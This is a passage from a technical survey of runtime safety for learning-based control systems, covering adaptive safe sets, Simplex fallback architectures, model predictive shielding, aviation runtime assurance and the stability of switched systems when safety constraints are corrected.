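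Extra variables quickly make a grid too large, so Borquez and colleagues train a neural network to represent the solution. Training penalises the network for departing from the equation that defines the value function at randomly chosen states and parameter values. In a problem with two vehicles, training took 1 hour and 15 minutes on one graphics card, and adding a parameter barely changed that time.

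In this problem, one vehicle tries to avoid another that may be trying to hit it. Both travel at 0.75 metres per second. A simulated engine failure cuts the first vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, which immediately puts it outside the safe set. Using the updated value function, the vehicle started evading at once and narrowly avoided a collision. With the old one, it kept heading for its goal, turned away too late and was hit. The quick update helped but did not guarantee safety, because the vehicle also needed the engine to recover in time.

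Borquez and colleagues also simulated a rocket landing on a drifting platform, with six state variables and one parameter for the platform's position. The rocket landed when it used the platform's current position and missed when it used the original one. Their largest problem had three vehicles, nine state variables and three parameters for the distances that counted as collisions. All these tests were simulations, and the team gives no formal guarantee that the network's safe sets are correct.

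The method also needs the current parameter values. If a robot's braking power is known only to be between 0.25 and 0.5, the method can use 0.25, because a robot that can stay safe with weak brakes can also do so with stronger ones. It can also assume the largest possible size for an obstacle that could only grow outward from a known position. An uncertain position is harder to handle, because taking the lowest h over all the possible positions can wrongly class states as safe, as it did for the two obstacles in Tonkens and colleagues' simulation.

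### One proof for a whole family of models

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, keep a formal guarantee by proving safety once for every model in a family. Their main example is a train that must stop before position e. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller knows only a lower bound θ_low and an upper bound φ_high. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on braking of at least θ_low·B − φ_high. From position x and speed v, it can stop in time if

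x + v²/(2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e.

Suppose the speed is 30 metres per second, B is 4 metres per second squared, and the controller starts with bounds of 0.5 for both θ and φ. It can guarantee braking of only 1.5 metres per second squared, so it must allow 300 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 for θ and 0.1 for φ, it can guarantee 3.5 metres per second squared and needs only 129 metres.

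Before deployment, an expert uses a theorem prover to establish four facts about the condition above, for all permitted values of the unknowns:

1. The condition implies that the train has not passed e.
2. If the condition holds before the controller acts, it still holds after the train has moved.
3. The controller always has at least one permitted action.
4. Better bounds can only make the condition easier to satisfy.

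During operation, the shield updates the bounds and puts them into the proved condition, so it needs no new proof. Feng and colleagues had 32 statements to prove across four case studies. The software proved 27 automatically or with trivial help, and they estimate that an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

The measurements are noisy, so the bounds have a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total failure probability, called the safety budget, and each new estimate uses up part of it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared and an estimate is allowed a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. With a single measurement, the shield needs a margin of 5.2 metres per second squared, which is too large to be useful. Averaging 100 independent measurements of the same quantity reduces the margin to 0.52. The choice of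 which measurements to average must not depend on their values, because using only the favourable ones would invalidate the guarantee.

Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with one that kept its initial bounds and with a learning system without a shield. The table gives averages over three training runs. The return is the total reward, with 10 points for reaching the goal and deductions for delay, among other things.

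| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return with a fixed shield | Return with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 102.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

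Neither shield allowed any crashes, and the adaptive shield took up less than 15 per cent of training time. But with the noisy sensor, raising the budget from one in ten million per episode to one in ten led to an average of 124 crashes in training.

In the river task, the constraint is partly unknown. A robot must cross a bridge at night without knowing where the bridge is, so the shield at first forbids crossing anywhere. The robot learned to approach the river, turn on a lamp and move along the bank until it detected the bridge. With the fixed shield, it never crossed. Unlike the robot on the tiled floor, the river robot could gather evidence without entering any place that might be forbidden.

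Because of the fourth fact, new information, including a correction, can make this method's shield more permissive but never stricter, so the initial bounds must already cover the worst case. If the train's brakes wear out during the journey and θ falls below θ_low, the proof no longer applies. Borquez and colleagues' method can then tighten the safe set, but without a proof that the result is correct.

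### Corrections outside the prepared family

Both methods require the designer to have anticipated the kind of correction the robot receives. A designer could prepare the home robot for any single rectangular zone by adding four parameters to its three state variables, and for a second zone by adding four more. But the command "don't spill the water" would concern the tilt of the liquid, which is not in the robot's state. Someone would have to extend the model, recompute the safe set and check the result. The robot would act on its old model in the meantime, so the full gap between learning the constraint and enforcing it would return.

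Models fitted to recorded behaviour have a similar limit. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to enlarge a model's range of possible behaviour when new data fall outside that range. The engineer must then repeat the reachability analysis to check that the system still stays far enough from unsafe states.

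The system may not detect that a correction lies outside the family. If the forbidden zone in the tile example also included the top left corner, the objections so far would still fit a rectangle on the right, and the cautious rule would permit the corner. Sometimes the evidence rules out every candidate, which shows that the family is wrong. The software must treat this as a warning, because with no candidates left, the cautious rule taken literally would permit every tile.

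Chou and colleagues tested such a case with a robot arm working near a shelf. The method initially assumed one box-shaped obstacle, but the arm bumped into another on a lower shelf. No single box could account for both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method switched to a two-box model, which raised the number of parameters from 6 to 12. The arm then planned a wider path and reached its goal. Finding the constraints consistent with the data took about 20 minutes, and planning took another 5 to 20. A robot arm can hold still for that long, but an aircraft in flight needs another way to stay safe during the computation.

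## Falling back to a verified controller

A system that cannot stop and wait for a new safety model needs a safe way to keep operating in the meantime. Engineers can build a second controller in advance, simple enough to verify, that takes over when the main one is about to do something dangerous. The best-known such design, Simplex, began as a way to replace control software in factories without shutting them down.

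### Upgrading software while a plant runs

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve its product. The improvement required minor software changes, but the line manager refused to install them. The technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down.

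Critical systems at the time usually ran copies of one program on several computers and acted on the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bug in the program, because every copy has the same bug. Voting also prevents gradual upgrades, a problem that Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the faulty pair outvotes the working computer and the system fails.

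Their alternative lets the programs give different commands as long as each program meets the same requirements. One computer controls the plant while the others check whether the plant stays within its limits. If they detect a violation, they replace the controlling computer within two sampling periods.

New software takes over in stages. It first receives live data and calculates commands that have no effect on the plant. Once its output has settled, the system switches the old program off and the new one on. If several programs change together and one switch fails, the system can return to the old versions. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the approach with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. The safety mechanism kept these changes from making control worse.

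### The switching test and its proof

Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller is capable but unverified, the baseline controller is simple and verified, and the decision module switches between them. The verification of the baseline covers a recoverable region R, a set of states with two properties:

1. R contains no failure states.
2. If the state is in R and the baseline acts, the next state is also in R.

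R is therefore a control invariant set inside the safe set. It is usually smaller because the safe set is defined for the best possible controller, while R depends on what this baseline does.

The decision module must switch to the baseline before the system leaves R, because the baseline guarantees safety only from states inside R. The module therefore predicts where each command from the advanced controller would take the system one time step later. If that state might lie outside R, the baseline acts instead. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways to make the prediction. The module can simulate one step if the model has no disturbances, or compute every state the system might reach if it does. A cruder method is to shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one step and switch whenever the system leaves the smaller region.

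They apply the test to a simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 metres per second. Its baseline brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers add 1 centimetre for anything that protrudes between two sensor beams. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. Ten times a second, the decision module simulates the next tenth of a second and rejects any command that would leave too little room.

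The proof of safety is by induction and assumes that the system starts in R. If the system is in R and the decision module accepts the advanced controller's command, the next state is also in R because the test has checked this. If the module rejects the command, the baseline acts and the next state is in R by the second property. The system therefore stays in R and never reaches a failure state. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same argument for learned controllers.

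The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller, so the guarantee holds even if programmers replace the controller every day or it rewrites itself while running.

### Conditions for relying on the baseline

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, one slow and verified, the other fast and unverified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

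In physical control, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. The system can still use the command safely if it can show that the resulting state is recoverable. Sha gives three conditions for this kind of design:

- **Protection:** faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the verified software.
- **Timeliness:** the verified software runs within its deadlines.
- **Fault tolerance:** the verified software works correctly despite every fault that the design assumes may occur.

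Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Pilots had flown with those laws for more than 25 years. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one is stable.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to meet these conditions when the advanced controller is a neural network. Such networks usually run on large operating systems with unpredictable timing and many openings for attackers. The system therefore divides one computer into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the network, and the other runs the safety monitor and baseline controller and has sole access to the sensors and motor. In tests on a real pendulum, the monitor ran every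 2 milliseconds, checking the pendulum's state and whether the network had missed a deadline. The slowest complete exchange with the network in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

The team left out the one-step prediction to save computing time, so the monitor reacted only after the pendulum had left the estimated recoverable region. The late reaction never caused a failure in their experiments because the estimate was cautious, but they acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They looked for false positive states by testing points along the region's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. They found none, though sampling cannot prove that none exist.

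### Retraining the advanced controller

In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off after a fault until a person turned it back on. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains its advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller runs the system. The neural controller continues to propose commands, and a simulator predicts the effect of each one, but the physical system doesn't carry them out. The training program penalises commands that would take the system outside the recoverable region and rewards the others for performance.

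Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a neural controller to balance a simulated pendulum, each for one million time steps. In one, the baseline replaced every unrecoverable command and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own command, and the baseline then brought the run to a safe end. They then tested each trained network without the baseline, from the same 1,000 starting states. The networks that had learned from replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every test, after about 15 steps on average. The networks that had received penalties never did so in runs of 500 steps. The result was the same for two learning algorithms, and when random safe commands replaced the baseline's.

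A likely reason is that the first group trained only on the corrected commands, so they got no signal that their own were bad. A fallback can therefore keep a system safe during training but leave its main controller dependent on the fallback.

Retraining also worked well for the rover. In 10,000 runs, the baseline took control 456 times and the network received about 71,000 updates. The table shows how the network then performed without the baseline in 1,000 test runs. The remaining runs timed out.

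| Training of the rover's network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 100 | 865 |
| Initial training plus 3 million more ordinary steps | 78 | 879 |
| Initial training plus about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 |

According to Phan and colleagues, the difference arises because retraining concentrates on states near the edge of the recoverable region, while ordinary training starts from random states.

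Their third case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the baseline can only turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if blood glucose will stay above the lower limit of 4 millimoles per litre once the pump is off. The team deliberately undertrained the network, and the baseline had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the next 9,600.

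The decision module can return control to the neural controller under either of two proposed rules. It can simulate the neural controller for a fixed number of steps, 10 in the pendulum and pancreas cases, and hand control back if the simulation would not trigger another switch. Or it can wait until the state is a set distance inside the switching boundary. The rover regains its neural controller when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps. The choice of rule does not affect the safety proof, because the switching test still checks every command, but frequent switching can cause stability problems.

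### A new constraint can invalidate the baseline

Simplex protects against changes to the advanced controller while the constraint stays the same. A correction changes the constraint, but the baseline's certificate refers to the old failure set. The baseline will still keep the system inside R, which may now contain forbidden states. The decision module will keep accepting commands that lead to those states, and the baseline itself may drive the system into one.

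Retraining does not solve this problem. The training program uses the same switching test to decide which commands to penalise, so the neural controller would learn to stay within the old limit more reliably.

The certificate remains valid if R contains no newly forbidden state. Otherwise, the designer must remove from R every state from which the baseline could enter the new forbidden zone. This is simpler than recomputing the safe set, because the designer can check each obstacle separately. The baseline is fixed, so its path is the same in every check, and if that path avoids each obstacle, it avoids all of them. The smaller region may leave out states that a better controller could have kept safe, but every state in it is safe under the baseline as long as the model is right.

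How quickly a designer can make this change depends on the baseline. For a controller that brakes to a stop, the test is a formula, and the only new input is the distance to the forbidden zone. At top speed, the rover can stop with the required clearance if the zone begins 0.5 metres ahead, but not if it begins 0.4 metres ahead. But after Phan and colleagues' baseline stops the rover, it uses sensor readings to pick a random safe direction and drives on. Distance sensors do not detect that a floor mat is forbidden, so the designer would have to add the mat as an artificial obstacle or make the rover stay where it stopped.

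The pancreas has no such formula, but a simulation can recheck its baseline. If a doctor raises the lower glucose limit from 4 to 4.5, the decision module can simulate the current state with the pump off until glucose begins to rise, and check whether it falls below 4.5 first. If the doctor lowers the upper limit instead, the baseline does not help, because turning off the pump does not lower high glucose.

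In the pendulum case, the recoverable region is an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx ≤ 1,

where x lists the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and P is a matrix that the designers computed with the baseline. The region's edge just reaches the pole's limit of 15 degrees from vertical. Suppose a correction tightens the limit to 10 degrees. The model is linear, so multiplying the starting state by two-thirds multiplies every later state under the baseline by two-thirds. Shrinking the ellipsoid to two-thirds of its width in every direction therefore gives a valid new region,

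xᵀPx ≤ 4/9.

This update takes almost no time, but the new region has only (2/3)⁴, or about a fifth, of the old one's volume. From states outside the new region, the pole may still stay within 10 degrees, but the certificate no longer guarantees this. If the correction instead forbade the middle of the track, where the baseline brings the cart to rest, no smaller ellipsoid would work and the engineers would need a different baseline.

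A complex baseline may offer no such shortcut. For example, the long record of the 747's control laws is evidence of how they performed under the limits that applied to those flights. If regulators imposed a new limit, engineers would have to show that the secondary controller stayed within it in every condition where it might take over.

A change in how the system moves breaks the other half of the certificate, the guarantee that the baseline keeps the system inside R. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) considers a cart whose damaged wheels increase its friction. It adds a monitor that estimates how far the system's motion departs from the model. If the departure is too large, or the state is about to leave the recoverable region, a more robust baseline takes over. Its region already allows for physical failures, provided that their effects stay within known bounds and the sensors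 and actuators keep working. The limits on the state are fixed, so the method covers damaged wheels but not a new rule about where the cart may go.

### Checking one fallback plan at a time

To judge a command, the decision module only has to check whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from the state the command leads to. It does not need the whole recoverable region. Model predictive shielding, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), simulates the backup controller from that state. The system accepts the command if, within N steps, the backup controller reaches a set in which it can stay safe forever. For a robot that can stop, a state is recoverable if the robot can brake safely to a halt from it. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends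 the method to random disturbances.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and do without a verified baseline. Their decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. The last command in the sequence must be one the system can safely repeat forever, such as staying still. At each time step:

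1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline proposes a full sequence that begins with that command.
3. The decision module checks the sequence against every disturbance the model allows. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the first command in storage and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.

The safety proof is again by induction. The system starts with a safe sequence of commands. Each step either replaces it with another safe sequence or carries out its next command, which leaves a safe remainder. If a check fails, or the decision module abandons it for taking too long, the system follows the stored plan. The system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the decision module and the model are right.

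In one simulation, seven robots had to cross a circle. At the eleventh step, the baseline proposed paths that crossed, so the decision module rejected them and the robots followed the previous plan out safely. In a harder test with 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets while staying at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7. For the seven robots, checking a plan with uncertain positions or motion took about 2 milliseconds or less. The range of possible positions widened over the course of the plan because a fixed list of commands cannot react to errors.

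The team also simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. The baseline was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. When three aircraft used the networks directly, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. The method also kept 15 aircraft apart, a problem with 240 state variables, far too many for a grid. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. On a single processor, it could therefore simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in the 2 seconds between decisions. A live system with longer plans would need faster code or more processors.

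*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) uses an optimiser to make the plan. At every step, the optimiser looks for an N-step plan that begins as close as possible to the learning controller's proposal, satisfies all constraints and ends in a known safe set. The plan includes feedback to correct for disturbances. If the optimiser finds no solution, the system follows the rest of its last successful plan. If the optimiser keeps failing until that plan runs out, the system will be in the safe set, where a backup controller takes over.

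Their method also learns about the system during operation by ruling out parameter values that do not fit the measurements. In a simulated chain of three masses joined by springs, this enlarged the set of states with a safe plan by 21 per cent, and with eight masses it doubled the set. The optimisation took an average of 6 milliseconds for three masses and 340 for eight. The simulated controller acted every 200 milliseconds, so the eight-mass optimisation was too slow for real-time use on that computer. The learning can only loosen the restrictions on the controller, because the constraints stay fixed.

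### When a correction invalidates the stored plan

Suppose a warehouse robot has stored the plan "forward, forward, turn into the loading bay, stop". It carries out the first command. At the next step, checking a new plan takes too long, so the robot goes forward again. Then the baseline proposes a path that would hit a shelf, and the decision module rejects it. The robot turns into the bay and stops, having stayed safe through several steps without a valid new plan.

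Suppose a person closes the loading bay just after the robot's first move. The stored plan now leads into the forbidden area. A decision module that knows about the new constraint can detect this by simulating the remaining commands again, but it still needs another plan. The proof started from a plan that was safe under the constraint in force, and the robot no longer has one. If the baseline can find a way to stop in the corridor that passes a check against both the old and new constraints, the induction can restart from that plan.

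If no plan passes, the robot should keep the old one, because it still avoids the shelves and walls and an unchecked command might not. The robot can keep looking for a compliant plan as it goes. A designer could also store several plans that end in different places, so that if the loading bay closed, the robot could still stop in the corridor.

Didier and colleagues' optimiser could adopt some new constraints quickly because it takes constraints as a list of linear inequalities. An operator could change a speed limit by changing one number before the next step. But the optimiser might find no solution under the new limit, and the algorithm would then return to its last plan, which satisfied the old limit. The safe set at the end of that plan might also contain states that the new limit forbids. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to check both the stored plan and the safe set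 against the new limit.

Minimising interventions also leaves less room for corrections. In a simulation with four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet because the required separation was 1,500 feet. Mehmood and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the aircraft stayed closer to their intended routes. But if the required separation had risen to 2,000 feet just before the closest approach, the aircraft flown by the neural networks alone would already have complied, while those under Black-Box Simplex would have needed a new manoeuvre at short notice.

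### Certification in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out how to use it for software that ordinary certification methods cannot cover. ASTM, an international standards organisation, developed the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft. A safety monitor watches the aircraft or the uncertified software, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. A person can take the place of either the uncertified software or the recovery function.

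*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the standard. If a flight function is safety-critical, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that regulators would have required of the function itself. For every condition in which the uncertified software may operate, designers also need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

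The coverage rule suggests an interim policy for a correction. If a new no-fly zone makes a recovery manoeuvre unsafe at some speeds or locations, the operator can forbid those speeds and locations until engineers have built and checked another manoeuvre. This works only for flights that have not yet entered the affected conditions, because an aircraft already in them still needs a safe way out.

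F3269-21 lets developers upgrade the uncertified software after certification with as little reapproval as possible, much as Sha and colleagues wanted for factories. A new safety constraint is harder to install because it changes the monitor and perhaps the recovery function. Engineers have to assure these parts again, since the easy upgrades depend on their assurance. The design therefore speeds up changes to the aircraft's capabilities more than changes to its safety limits.

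### Controllers that keep learning

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies Simplex to controllers that continue to learn after deployment. It pairs a learning "student" with a verified "teacher" based on a physical model. The teacher takes over when the student's actions become unsafe and also corrects what the student learns. The design is meant to keep the system safe at every stage of learning, even if the student never succeeds. Because this guarantee depends on the teacher, a correction to the constraint would have to reach the teacher.

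If the system also has to learn how it moves, the fallback check becomes probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. The shield accepts a command if the backup controller is sufficiently likely to return the system to a known safe set within N steps. Each check has a small chance of missing a failure, and the risk accumulates over time. If that chance is at most one in a million per check, the chance of missing at least one failure in 1,000 checks is at most one in 1,000. As with a physical plan, a new constraint could make the known safe set unsafe, which this probability would not account for.

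*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the last line of protection for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models to interpret their surroundings or plan. Each component would have a contract stating what it assumes and what it must deliver. If an updated model meets the same contract, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again. The paper also proposes a "living assurance specification" that links each safety rule to the tests, proofs and monitors that depend on it, so that engineers could trace which of these a correction affects. It leaves open, among other questions, how such a specification should change when deployment reveals unforeseen conditions.

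## Stability and safety when controllers switch repeatedly

A correction that sends a system to a fallback controller causes at least two switches, one into the fallback and one back to normal operation once the new safety model is ready. If corrections keep arriving, the system keeps switching, and this can make it swing further and further from its target even when each controller would reliably settle it on its own.

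*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) surveys three problems: finding conditions for stability under any sequence of switches, finding conditions for stability under certain useful kinds of sequence, and constructing sequences that make a system stable. The designer does not control when corrections arrive, so a guarantee that holds only for slow switching also depends on how often people and sensors detect errors.

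### Two stable systems that are unstable together

Here, a system is stable if it always settles at its target and a small disturbance pushes it only slightly off target. TU Delft's lecture slides, *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, give a standard example of two stable systems that become unstable when combined. The state is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target is zero for both.

System 1: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −100x₁ − x₂

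System 2: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂, dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − x₂

The two coefficient matrices have the same eigenvalues, −1 ± 31.6i. The real part, −1, means each system's swings shrink in proportion to e^(−t), and the imaginary part means the state circles the target about once every 0.2 seconds. Both systems therefore spiral into the target, but the spirals are elongated. System 1's are about three times as long in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction, and system 2's are the reverse.

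Suppose system 1 runs whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and system 2 runs whenever they have the same sign. From (1, 0), system 1 moves the state along the long side of its spiral to about (0, −3.0) in a twentieth of a second. System 2 then moves it to about (−9.1, 0). Every quarter turn triples the distance from the target, so after one full turn the state is 82 times as far away as when it started. If the rule is reversed, each quarter turn cuts the distance to less than a third, and the combination settles much faster than either system alone.

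### Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, which assigns to each state a number that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. For system 1, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² works, because

dV₁/dt = 20x₁(−x₁ + 10x₂) + 2x₂(−100x₁ − x₂) = −20x₁² − 2x₂² = −2V₁.

For system 2, the function V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² also decreases at a rate of 2 per second. But when system 2 takes over at (0, −3.0), V₁ is about 9 and V₂ is about 90. The switch doesn't change the state, but the relevant energy is now V₂, which is ten times as large as V₁. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, attribute this kind of instability to frequent switches adding energy faster than the system can lose it.

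If a single function V decreases under every controller, it is a common Lyapunov function, and the system is stable however often it switches. The pair above therefore has no common Lyapunov function. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews proofs of the converse for linear systems, which is that a system stable under every possible sequence of switches has a common Lyapunov function.

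If the fallback and the normal controller are built around one common function, stability does not depend on how often corrections arrive. For linear systems, a common function is easy to find when the controllers' matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. Lin and Antsaklis give a method for this case that solves one equation per controller. In general the search is hard. The TU Delft slides include a pair of systems that has a common function but no quadratic one, which is the kind that standard software looks for, and Shorten and colleagues report that the function can be arbitrarily complicated. A correction may also require a controller that nobody has built yet, and the common function would have to decrease under that controller too.

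Simulating many regular schedules of switches does not fully establish stability, because corrections are unlikely to arrive on a periodic schedule. Checking constant and periodic switching is enough for systems with two state variables, but *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that larger systems can be stable under every periodic schedule and unstable under an irregular one.

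If the controllers have no common Lyapunov function, each can have its own. Branicky introduced these multiple Lyapunov functions in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (1993) and developed them further in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (1998). Whenever a controller takes over again, its function must have a lower value than when it last handed over. The state then stays near the target, and it converges if the values fall by a sufficient margin each time. The two-matrix example fails this test the first time system 1 resumes, because V₁ has risen from about 9 at the handover to about 820.

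A decision module could enforce the condition during operation by recording the normal controller's V when the fallback takes over and returning control only once V is below that value. This works for any pattern of corrections. However, the fallback may hold the system at a state where V is too high, and normal operation would then never resume.

### How slowly the controllers must switch

A designer can also rely on the time between switches. Suppose each controller's function falls at a rate of at least λ while that controller is active:

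dVᵢ/dt ≤ −λVᵢ.

Suppose also that no two of the functions ever differ by more than a factor μ, so that each switch multiplies the relevant V by at most μ. After N switches in t seconds,

V(t) ≤ μᴺ e^(−λt) V(0).

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, limit N by requiring that every interval of length t contain at most N₀ + t/τ switches. Here τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. Substituting this limit gives

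V(t) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t) V(0).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if ln μ/τ is less than λ, which means

τ > ln μ / λ.

Hespanha and Morse prove that a suitable family of stable systems stays stable under switching if the average dwell time is long enough, and Kundu and Chatterjee (2017), in *Stabilizing switching signals*, state the threshold in this form. If μ is 4 and λ is 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed 2.8 seconds. With two switches per correction, the system can stay stable with one correction about every 5.5 seconds on average, provided the fallback is as stable as the normal controller.

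Kundu and Chatterjee note that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that switches faster may still be stable. The two-matrix example, however, becomes unstable when it switches only slightly faster than the threshold. In that example, μ is 10 and λ is 2, which gives a threshold of 1.15 seconds. If the systems alternate every 1.142 seconds, starting from (1, 0), the state is just under 1 per cent further from the target at each switch than at the previous one.

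A larger chatter bound N₀ means the system may go further before it settles, but does not affect whether it eventually settles. With μ = 4, a burst of three extra switches can multiply the bound on V by 64. Kundu and Chatterjee also warn against treating N₀ as a new allowance for each interval. It is the total number of switches allowed beyond one every τ seconds over the whole life of the system.

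A simpler rule is to require a minimum time between any two switches. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) shows by counterexample that a minimum time that guarantees stability may not be long enough as an average. The threshold ln μ/λ is valid for both rules, but an engineer who finds by a more exact analysis that a minimum of 2 seconds is safe can't assume that an average of 2 seconds is also safe.

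A minimum time also forces the system to keep a controller that turns out to be wrong. Hespanha and Morse point out that in a nonlinear system, the state can then grow without limit before the next switch is due. They studied a supervisor that chooses among m candidate controllers for a poorly modelled process. The supervisor keeps a running error score for each candidate's model, and it switches only when the current score exceeds the best one by a set fraction h. If old errors fade from the scores at a rate ν, the average time between switches is at least

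ln(1 + h)/(2νm).

With five candidates, h = 1 and ν = 0.02 per second, this is 3.5 seconds. The supervisor can still switch quickly when one model becomes much worse than another, and the result allows for noise and disturbances. But this kind of switching suits gradual evidence about how a process behaves, and a system should not wait for an error score to double when a person has just forbidden an area of the floor.

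### An interim controller that is itself unstable

The interim controller may not be stable. For example, small deviations can grow while a system follows a stored list of commands. *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems* (Zhai, Hu and colleagues, 2000) shows that the whole system can still be stable if it switches rarely enough on average and spends relatively little total time in unstable modes.

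Suppose V can grow at 0.2 per second in the interim mode, each gap lasts 3 seconds, and μ and λ are 4 and 0.5 as before. The two switches multiply the bound on V by 4² = 16, and the growth during the gap multiplies it by e^0.6 ≈ 1.8. Normal operation then has to shrink V by the product of the two. If it lasts T seconds, this requires

λT > 2 ln μ + 0.6,

so T must exceed about 6.7 seconds. Each correction then takes up 9.7 seconds in total, including the gap. The following table shows how changes to the design affect the result.

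| Design | Normal operation needed between corrections |
|---|---|
| Original values | 6.7 seconds |
| Gap shortened from 3 seconds to 1.5 | 6.1 seconds |
| V stays constant in the interim mode | 5.5 seconds |
| μ reduced from 4 to 2 | 4.0 seconds |
| Interim mode as stable as normal operation | 2.5 seconds |

Doubling the solver's speed helps very little here because the switches cause most of the problem. It would be better to work on a stable fallback or on making the two controllers' Lyapunov functions more alike.

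A longer gap requires a longer recovery. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems with Both Stable and Unstable* (2021) derives the time needed in the stable mode as a function of the time just spent in the unstable mode. With the figures above, each extra second of gap requires another 0.4 seconds of normal operation.

If corrections arrive faster than this, the guarantee fails. With 5 seconds of normal operation between gaps, the bound on V grows by a factor of 2.4 per correction, or 78 after five corrections. The bound is pessimistic, so the system may still be stable, but the designer can no longer prove it.

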